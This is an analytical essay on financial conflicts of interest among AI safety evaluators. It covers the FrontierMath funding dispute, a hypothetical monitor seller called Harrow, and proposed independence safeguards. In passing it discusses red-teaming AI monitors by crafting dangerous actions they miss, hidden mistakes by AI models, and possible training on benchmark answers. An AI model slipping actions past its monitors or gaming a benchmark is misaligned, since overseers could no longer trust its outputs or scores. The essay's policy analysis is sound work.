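The medical evidence on sponsorship suggests how often doctors would err by dismissing or accepting every favorable industry study. If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favor a product, about 64 of 100 industry studies do. If bias explains the whole difference, 50 of those 64, or 78%, would have been favorable under any sponsor. A doctor who dismissed all 64 would throw out 50 sound results to avoid 14 biased ones, while a doctor who accepted them all because the companies had disclosed their role would be misled 14 times.

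Disclosure can even increase trust. Cain gives the example of a patient whose doctor mentions that a drug's maker funds her research. The patient may conclude that the doctor is unusually open, or that she must know a lot about the drug. Many people accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being affected. A bank that has worked happily with an evaluator for two years could easily think the same way about that evaluator.

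Readers can judge a seller's findings better by asking which result the seller would have preferred than by distrusting every finding equally. Harrow, for example, benefits from a study showing that hidden mistakes are common and from one showing that its monitor catches them, but is hurt by one showing that the monitor misses many of them. The third study deserves more trust than the other two, although Harrow paid for all three and disclosed the same conflict of interest in each.

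### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over funding and trust in AI testing involves Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that doesn't sell protection against AI risks. Epoch wanted a benchmark of new mathematics problems that would challenge the best models. It approached several funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for most of the work.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

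More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems for FrontierMath, Epoch's math benchmark. To prevent leaks, they signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or use certain online tools. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, which had funded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that on December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, when earlier models could solve no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

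Many of the mathematicians still didn't know who was funding the project. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that before agreeing to take part, contributors should have known who was paying and that their work might help make AI more capable. The contractor thought most people had believed that only Epoch would have the problems and run the tests.

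Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and wrote that Epoch should have refused any deal that hid the funder from contributors. The contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was providing money, but not which one. It later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling all of them that an AI company was the sponsor.

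Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Several readers wanted the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept its word.

FrontierMath contributors disagreed about how serious the matter was. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that some of them might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's funding and access. A mathematician on the project replied that it had been fairly obvious from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the natural guess. The mathematician had drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it, and was later glad to have stayed. Another forum user pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would for a job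 commissioned by OpenAI.

OpenAI also lost some trust. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of claims about human-level AI, called its presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted by Meyer (2025). He wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and exactly how it had used the problems.

### Was anything wrong with the scores?

None of this showed that o3's score was false. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch was still preparing those problems, although Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that they already existed.

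*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that when Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved only about 10% of the problems. The low score had ordinary explanations. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems instead of 180, and the released model was smaller than the one OpenAI had demonstrated, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Customers could fairly complain that the headline figure came from a model they couldn't use, but that complaint had nothing to do with who funded the test.

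Epoch AI later compared OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with the same models on problems whose solutions Epoch held back. The scores come from Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
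| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

A model that had memorized solutions should do better in the first column. On Tier 4 both models did worse there, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But Epoch held back the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so that comparison has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points and could easily miss a moderate advantage.

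The comparison also can't detect a subtler use of the problems. A developer that can run a difficult test whenever it likes can try many changes to its models and keep those that raise the score, without training on the answers. This would improve the models at mathematics generally, so they would do better on the held-back problems too. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. One forum user found this believable because OpenAI had received the problems so soon before it announced o3. Another doubted that access was worth much, since OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians. Both arguments are reasonable, but outsiders can't confirm what OpenAI did.

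FrontierMath did have serious errors, though apparently not because of its funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released the next month addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12. The people who argued about OpenAI's access in January 2025 were right to object to the secrecy, but knowing who funded the benchmark would not have helped them find these errors.

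### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agree to take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. FrontierMath's page now mentions OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems, and refers readers to a conflict of interest statement.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the group's larger donors and clients. It gives the size of most donations but not of client payments, and it may leave out contracts under $30,000. Before accepting paid work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which some readers may consider another conflict of interest.

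The dispute doesn't seem to have driven away Epoch's main supporters. Coefficient Giving, its largest donor, gave $8.5 million in April 2025, three months after the apology, and $22.7 million in October 2026. OpenAI hired Epoch again in 2026 for work that included auditing FrontierMath's data. But donors and developers can ask Epoch questions in private, so their continued support is weak evidence that the mathematicians or the public trust it.

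### Testing a competitor's monitor

An organization that sells a monitor has an additional conflict of interest when it assesses another organization's. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors while selling its own.

Such a seller could win customers with a harsh report or keep the developer's goodwill with a favorable one. These motives don't necessarily cancel out, because one could be much stronger than the other. A seller could also satisfy both by praising the developer's monitor and then advising customers to add a second one from another company, which may be sound advice.

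The main argument for letting sellers test monitors is that few other people are as good at it. To find out what a monitor misses, testers have to invent dangerous actions that it will classify as routine, and people who build monitors practice this on their own product. A neutral tester without that experience might find nothing wrong with a poor monitor. Customers who ignore a competitor's assessment may also have only the developer's description of its own monitor, which isn't neutral either.

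How far to trust the assessment depends on what Harrow claims. If Harrow reports that it got a particular command past a developer's monitor, the developer can repeat the attempt, so inventing a fault would be risky. A claim that Harrow searched thoroughly and found little is much harder to check.

Overall scores and rankings depend on the choice of tests, so they are less reliable than either company's individual results might suggest. Suppose Harrow's monitor catches 90% of hidden mistakes and 60% of data leaks, while the developer's monitor catches 50% of hidden mistakes and 95% of leaks. On a test with 80 hidden mistakes and 20 leaks, Harrow's monitor would catch 84 problems and the developer's 59. With 20 hidden mistakes and 80 leaks, Harrow's would catch 66 and the developer's 86. Harrow could honestly prefer the first test because it has spent years studying hidden mistakes and thinks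 they matter most. Its ranking would then favor its own product even though every result in its report was accurate.

### What would people require before trusting an AI evaluator?

Very little evidence exists on this question. No one seems to have surveyed policymakers, business customers or the public in 2025 or 2026 on whether they would believe an AI evaluator that sells a monitor, or what it would have to disclose or give up first.

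Anthropic's statement on evaluators' financial independence and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter show what people in the field consider proper, but an outsider might ask for more or care about something else. For example, researchers who criticized OpenAI's embedded program in November 2026 complained mainly about the assessors' limited access.

Researchers could adapt Kesselheim's experiment to find out. They could show officials and business customers short reports on an invented AI model. The reports would vary in whether the model passed, how rigorous the tests were (three levels), and whether a developer, a charity or the evaluator's own product sales paid for them, making 18 versions. If 269 people read three reports each, as in the original study, about 45 would read each version. The researchers should not tell participants that the study is about funding. Comparing responses to the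 passing and failing reports would show whether readers discount everything a seller publishes, or mainly the findings that would help it sell more monitors.

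## Which safeguards keep an assessor independent of its income?

People writing rules for AI evaluators have borrowed heavily from accounting. Most of the rules limit where an evaluator's money may come from or what else it may sell, and a few would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

One way to compare the rules is to apply them to a single organization. Suppose Harrow, the invented company that sells a monitor for hidden mistakes, receives $20 million a year. Donors give $9 million, banks and other ordinary businesses pay $8 million for the monitor, and one developer, whose models Harrow also assesses, provides $3 million.

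### A limit on income from one client

Brundage and colleagues think an audit firm should avoid "material" dependence on any one client, meaning revenue large enough that someone could reasonably see it as a threat to independence. Other industries usually put the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The developer provides 15% of Harrow's income, so Harrow exceeds a 10% limit and is exactly at a 15% one. Harrow has no other developer clients, so its total income from developers is also 15%, which exceeds FAR.AI's 10% cap on money from all developers together.

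The result depends on whether donations count as income. Without them, Harrow earns $11 million, and the developer pays 27% of that. A rule that counts only fees would treat Harrow as heavily dependent on the developer, even though its donors would keep giving if the developer left. Counting donations seems more sensible if they are secure for several years than if donors renew them annually.

To meet a cap of 10% of total income, Harrow could keep only about $1.9 million of the developer's $3 million, or it could keep all of it and raise another $10 million elsewhere, probably by selling many more monitors. Selling more monitors would make Harrow less dependent on the developer but increase its financial interest in making hidden mistakes look dangerous, which the cap doesn't address.

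Banning evaluators from selling products to anyone would make them more dependent on developers. Without the $8 million from ordinary businesses, Harrow's income would fall to $12 million, and the developer's share would rise to 25%.

Brundage and colleagues don't propose a specific limit for AI, but they suggest that it may need to be higher than 10% or 15%. There are so few frontier developers that many evaluators could not stay below those levels.

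### Fees that depend on the result

Nearly all the proposed rules forbid a developer from paying more for a favorable finding, and OpenAI and Apollo already follow such a rule. Harrow receives its $3 million whatever it reports, so it complies. The ban doesn't hurt honest evaluators, but evaluators can still hope that a favorable finding will win them another contract.

### What else the developer buys

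Brundage and colleagues also want restrictions on non-audit services. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and conclude that an organization that verifies AI systems should not sell advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates. Some of them work for AI evaluation organizations, so they have a stake in how this market develops.

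A ban on self-review is narrower than a ban on selling anything else to the developer. Whether Harrow passes depends on what the $3 million paid for:

- **Assessments only.** Harrow sells the developer no product, so it passes both bans.
- **Assessments and a monitor for coding agents.** The developer pays $1 million for assessments and $2 million for the monitor, and Harrow assesses how well the developer controls its coding agents. Harrow would be grading its own product, so it fails both bans.
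- **Assessments and a monitor used elsewhere.** The developer pays the same amounts, but the monitor watches agents in its accounts department, and Harrow tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Harrow isn't reviewing its own work, so it passes a ban on self-review. But a harsh report could still cost it the $2 million, so it fails the wider ban.

The wider ban is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether the monitor affects the question under review. It also reduces fee dependence. If Harrow gave up the $2 million monitor contract, the developer would provide $1 million of Harrow's remaining $18 million in income, or 5.6%, which is within the 10% cap.

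However, a company that cared only about money would give up the $1 million assessment and keep the $2 million contract. The ban would then end the conflict of interest, but the assessment would lose its assessor. This matters less if other qualified evaluators can take over the work.

Advice is harder to separate from assessment than software is. When an auditor finds a weakness, the developer will usually ask how to fix it, and the next audit will then assess the auditor's own suggestion. A 2025 draft of AB 1405, California's bill on AI auditors, required auditors to explain how a company could comply with state law (California Legislature, 2025). Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the evaluator describe the problem and the evidence that would show it had been solved, leaving the developer to find the solution or pay someone else to find it.

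### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' working conditions as well as their finances. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need to be able to send the model any questions they like and, ideally, to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to repeat and change their tests, and they must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of its results.

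AEF-1 addresses financial influence mainly by requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also prohibits payment that depends on the result and excludes anyone who directly owns shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does.

Harrow could probably meet these financial terms by disclosing its income from the developer, if nobody on the assessment team has shares to declare. In a useful disclosure, Harrow would state what fraction of its income comes from the developer, list what the developer bought and explain whether the assessment covers any of it. Readers would learn much less from "We have a commercial relationship with the developer."

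Disclosure takes little effort, but Harrow may need the developer's permission, since contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential. Disclosure also doesn't remove bias, and in the coin-jar experiment it led advisers to exaggerate more. It works best when readers can act on it, for example by asking for a second assessment.

Adan and colleagues think AEF-1 leaves out the earlier question of whether an evaluator can get the resources it needs on acceptable terms. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, and credits from an AI provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.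 By this standard, Harrow's $9 million in grants protects its independence better than $9 million in free model use would.

An evaluator could also meet every rule about income and still lack the access and influence that Apollo considered necessary in its September 2026 principles for embedded evaluations.

### Would the Illinois law bar a product contract?

Illinois has turned some of these ideas into law. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and at least one very large model to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements for its safety framework, a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe.

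The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", but it doesn't define "financial interest". The developer may pay the auditor "for its services", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results.

The clause clearly covers ownership, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for this audit while it owned Goodfire shares. A product contract is harder to classify. In ordinary usage, a company that sells software to a customer doesn't have a financial interest "in" that customer, and the permission to pay for services isn't limited to audits. On this reading, Harrow could audit the developer while also selling it a monitor.

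McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill, supports a stricter reading, describing the rule as allowing no financial interest "other than payment for the service". If the audit fee is the only exception, the monitor contract could disqualify Harrow. The contract's terms might also matter, because Harrow has more reason to please a developer that can cancel a subscription than one that has already paid for a license.

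The Act also requires an "independent audit" that follows generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. This requirement may be more useful against self-review, because accountants' standards treat self-review as a threat to independence. A court could therefore find that Harrow's audit was not independent even if the monitor contract was not a financial interest. But AI has no generally accepted auditing standards yet, so it is unclear what the requirement means for a monitor.

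An ordinary product sale probably doesn't violate the financial-interest clause. But a developer would take a real legal risk if it hired Harrow to audit safeguards that included Harrow's own monitor. The state could settle the question by listing the services an auditor may not sell to a client, as Congress did for accountants.

The clause has other gaps. It names only the developer and the auditor, so a sister company of Harrow might be able to sell the monitor. It also doesn't expressly bar staff who own shares in the developer, although the auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

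Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size. Officials may also struggle to judge an audit's quality because the developer can redact the report before publishing it, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

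### Europe's exception for missing assessors

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. MINT Lab's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that signatories must also give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

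Brundage and colleagues point out that the requirement applies only to the extent that a developer can find qualified evaluators. The exception is reasonable in a new field, but it can cause strict independence rules to prevent the assessments they are meant to improve. If Europe disqualified Harrow because of its monitor and no other evaluator had the same expertise, the developer might be able to proceed without an outside evaluation.

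### Separate teams and mission directors

Harrow could also put its testers and product engineers under different managers, keep the developer's confidential information away from the engineers, and base the testers' pay on the quality of their assessments. Apollo Research already has a policy of sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical.

Separating teams can stop a sales manager from editing a report or a product engineer from using a developer's secrets, but testers may still know that the developer is a large customer, and those who own Harrow shares would still profit from monitor sales. The Indian rating agencies sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, yet their consulting clients still received higher ratings. Separation also means that testers and engineers learn less from each other, which loses some of the benefit of doing both kinds of work.

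Mission directors, like those who hold Apollo's mission seats, are better placed to prevent a few large mistakes than many small ones. If they have a veto, they could stop Harrow from selling its monitor to a developer it assesses. They would rarely notice when a tester describes a failure as "minor". They also depend on managers for information, so Harrow could require its staff to send the directors every finding that Harrow delays or decides not to publish. This would take little effort and address the kind of suppression that outsiders are least able to detect.

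*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests two further measures for evaluators who work inside a developer: rotating them, and making them disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Rotation is meant to keep evaluators from growing too close to the developer's staff. But it also removes people who have learned where to look for problems in the developer's systems, and their replacements have to learn this from scratch.

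A strict ban on hiring people who recently left a developer would have serious drawbacks for similar reasons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such people could do a narrow technical task as subcontractors, while someone without recent ties leads the audit. They want lead auditors to sign their findings, as Illinois requires, partly to discourage them from acting as a front for someone else.

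### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays an assessor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They studied 473 factories and randomly chose 233 of them for the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

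1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the factory for payment.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements agreed with these re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

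Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator could punish serious violations.

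This is stronger evidence than the studies of accountants or rating agencies, because the researchers assigned the payment system at random and knew the true pollution levels. But the experiment tested the random assignment of auditors, the central pool and the re-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI program that copied only the pool might achieve much less.

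Re-checks may be easier for AI than for chimneys in one respect, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second evaluator can test an identical saved copy of a model. If Harrow reported that a model hid its mistakes in 2% of tasks and the re-check found 12%, someone should ask why. The re-check would catch careless or dishonest testing, but it couldn't show whether Harrow had chosen the right test. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure scheming.

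The Gujarat experiment also complicates the ban on payment that depends on results. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, which gave them a reason to report high pollution when they found it. An AI rule could allow a similar bonus, as long as someone other than the developer paid it and it rewarded agreement with the re-check, whether the model passed or failed.

### A board to assign credit raters

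The United States came close to trying third-party assignment in finance. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose which credit rating agency gave a complex security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, but it could not have picked the most generous agency. It could have bought more ratings afterward.

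The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and then, if it found that a rule was needed, adopt it or a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but never set up the board.

Opponents reasonably objected that agencies with guaranteed work might have less reason to improve, that a board would need a way to judge which agencies were good enough, and that investors might treat a rating from an assigned agency as officially approved. A board could answer the first objection by giving more work to agencies with better records, but it would need years of data on defaults to compare them. A board assigning AI assessors would have even less evidence.

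### A common fund for AI assessments

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. A law would require companies to pay into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A separate body would decide which evaluators were qualified and inspect some of their work, including a random sample. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

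Their main model for collecting the money is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which American companies must fund by law. They also consider Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust meant to fund the board for six years. The trust keeps Meta from paying board members directly, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money. A voluntary fund for AI evaluators could have the same weakness.

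Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that would be easier to start. Developers would pool their money, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the first payments. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by canceling its fee, but a finding that all the developers disliked could still threaten the fund.

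Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, now runs AVERI, an audit research institute. According to MINT Lab, AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". It seems more important to stop developers from choosing their evaluator than to stop them from paying it. A developer that must pay whichever evaluator a board assigns has little to offer in return for leniency, even if it pays the evaluator directly.

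A fund would pay Harrow's $1 million assessment fee and might assign Harrow to a different developer next year. This would not affect the $2 million monitor contract, so third-party assignment also needs a ban on other sales to the same developer. Assignment could also make evaluators dependent on the fund's administrator. An administrator who wanted to avoid trouble might prefer evaluators who finished quickly and rarely upset anyone.

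The table applies each safeguard to Harrow, assuming the developer pays $1 million for assessments and $2 million for a monitor that watches its coding agents, which Harrow also assesses.

| Safeguard | Result for Harrow | What it can prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees tied to results | Passes | Direct payment for a good report | Hope of another contract | Almost none |
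| Disclosure | Passes if it reports the $3 million and the monitor | Hidden conflicts | Bias that readers can't correct for | The developer may have to agree |
| 10% cap on developer income | Fails at 15% | Heavy dependence on one client | Harrow's interest in selling monitors | $1.1 million in lost fees, or $10 million in new income |
| Ban on self-review | Fails | Harrow grading its own monitor | Product sales unrelated to the assessment | The monitor contract or the assessment |
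| Ban on other sales to the assessed developer | Fails | Using a product contract to reward or punish Harrow | Pressure through the assessment fee or access | $2 million in sales |
| Separate teams | Possible without losing any income | Interference by sales staff; misuse of secrets | Loyalty to the company; staff shareholdings | Less shared knowledge |
| Mission directors | Possible without losing any income | Major decisions against the mission, if they have a veto | Small judgments in reports | Slower decisions |
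| Assignment and payment by a third party | Assessment fee passes; monitor contract remains | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Product sales and control of access | A new institution, probably a new law |

### Can a small field afford strict rules?

Every rule that excludes some evaluators leaves more work for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum considers few outside organizations capable of rigorous and secure assessments. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. Starting early is sensible for each developer, but it could leave many of the best evaluators with commercial ties before officials decide which ties to allow.

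At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI for specialist nonprofits and government institutes. More than 100 of them were technical staff at UK AISI. Suppose 150 people outside government can now do this work, and auditing each of six developers takes ten of them half a year. The audits would take 30 person-years, a fifth of the available time. If conflict-of-interest rules excluded half the evaluators, the same audits would take 40% of the remaining evaluators' time, which seems manageable.

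More frequent audits would change that. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months. If each assessment took as much work as the annual audits in this example, they would use 80% of the remaining evaluators' time and leave little for research into better tests. Evaluators would run out sooner in some specialties. If only three groups can properly test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and two of them sell products to the developer, only one is left for random assignment.

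Officials could reduce the shortage of evaluators by excluding each one only from work affected by its conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting several organizations share an assessment, with one responsible for the whole. Harrow could then test for biological risks at a developer that doesn't buy its monitor, while another evaluator assesses the coding agents at a developer that buys the monitor.

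Evaluators can already afford a ban on selling other products or services to developers they assess. Harrow would lose $2 million in sales but could keep its $8 million from banks and other businesses, along with its grants. A 10% cap would be much harder to meet while so few developers buy assessments. It could start higher and fall as evaluators find other income, so that it doesn't force organizations that nobody can yet replace to close.
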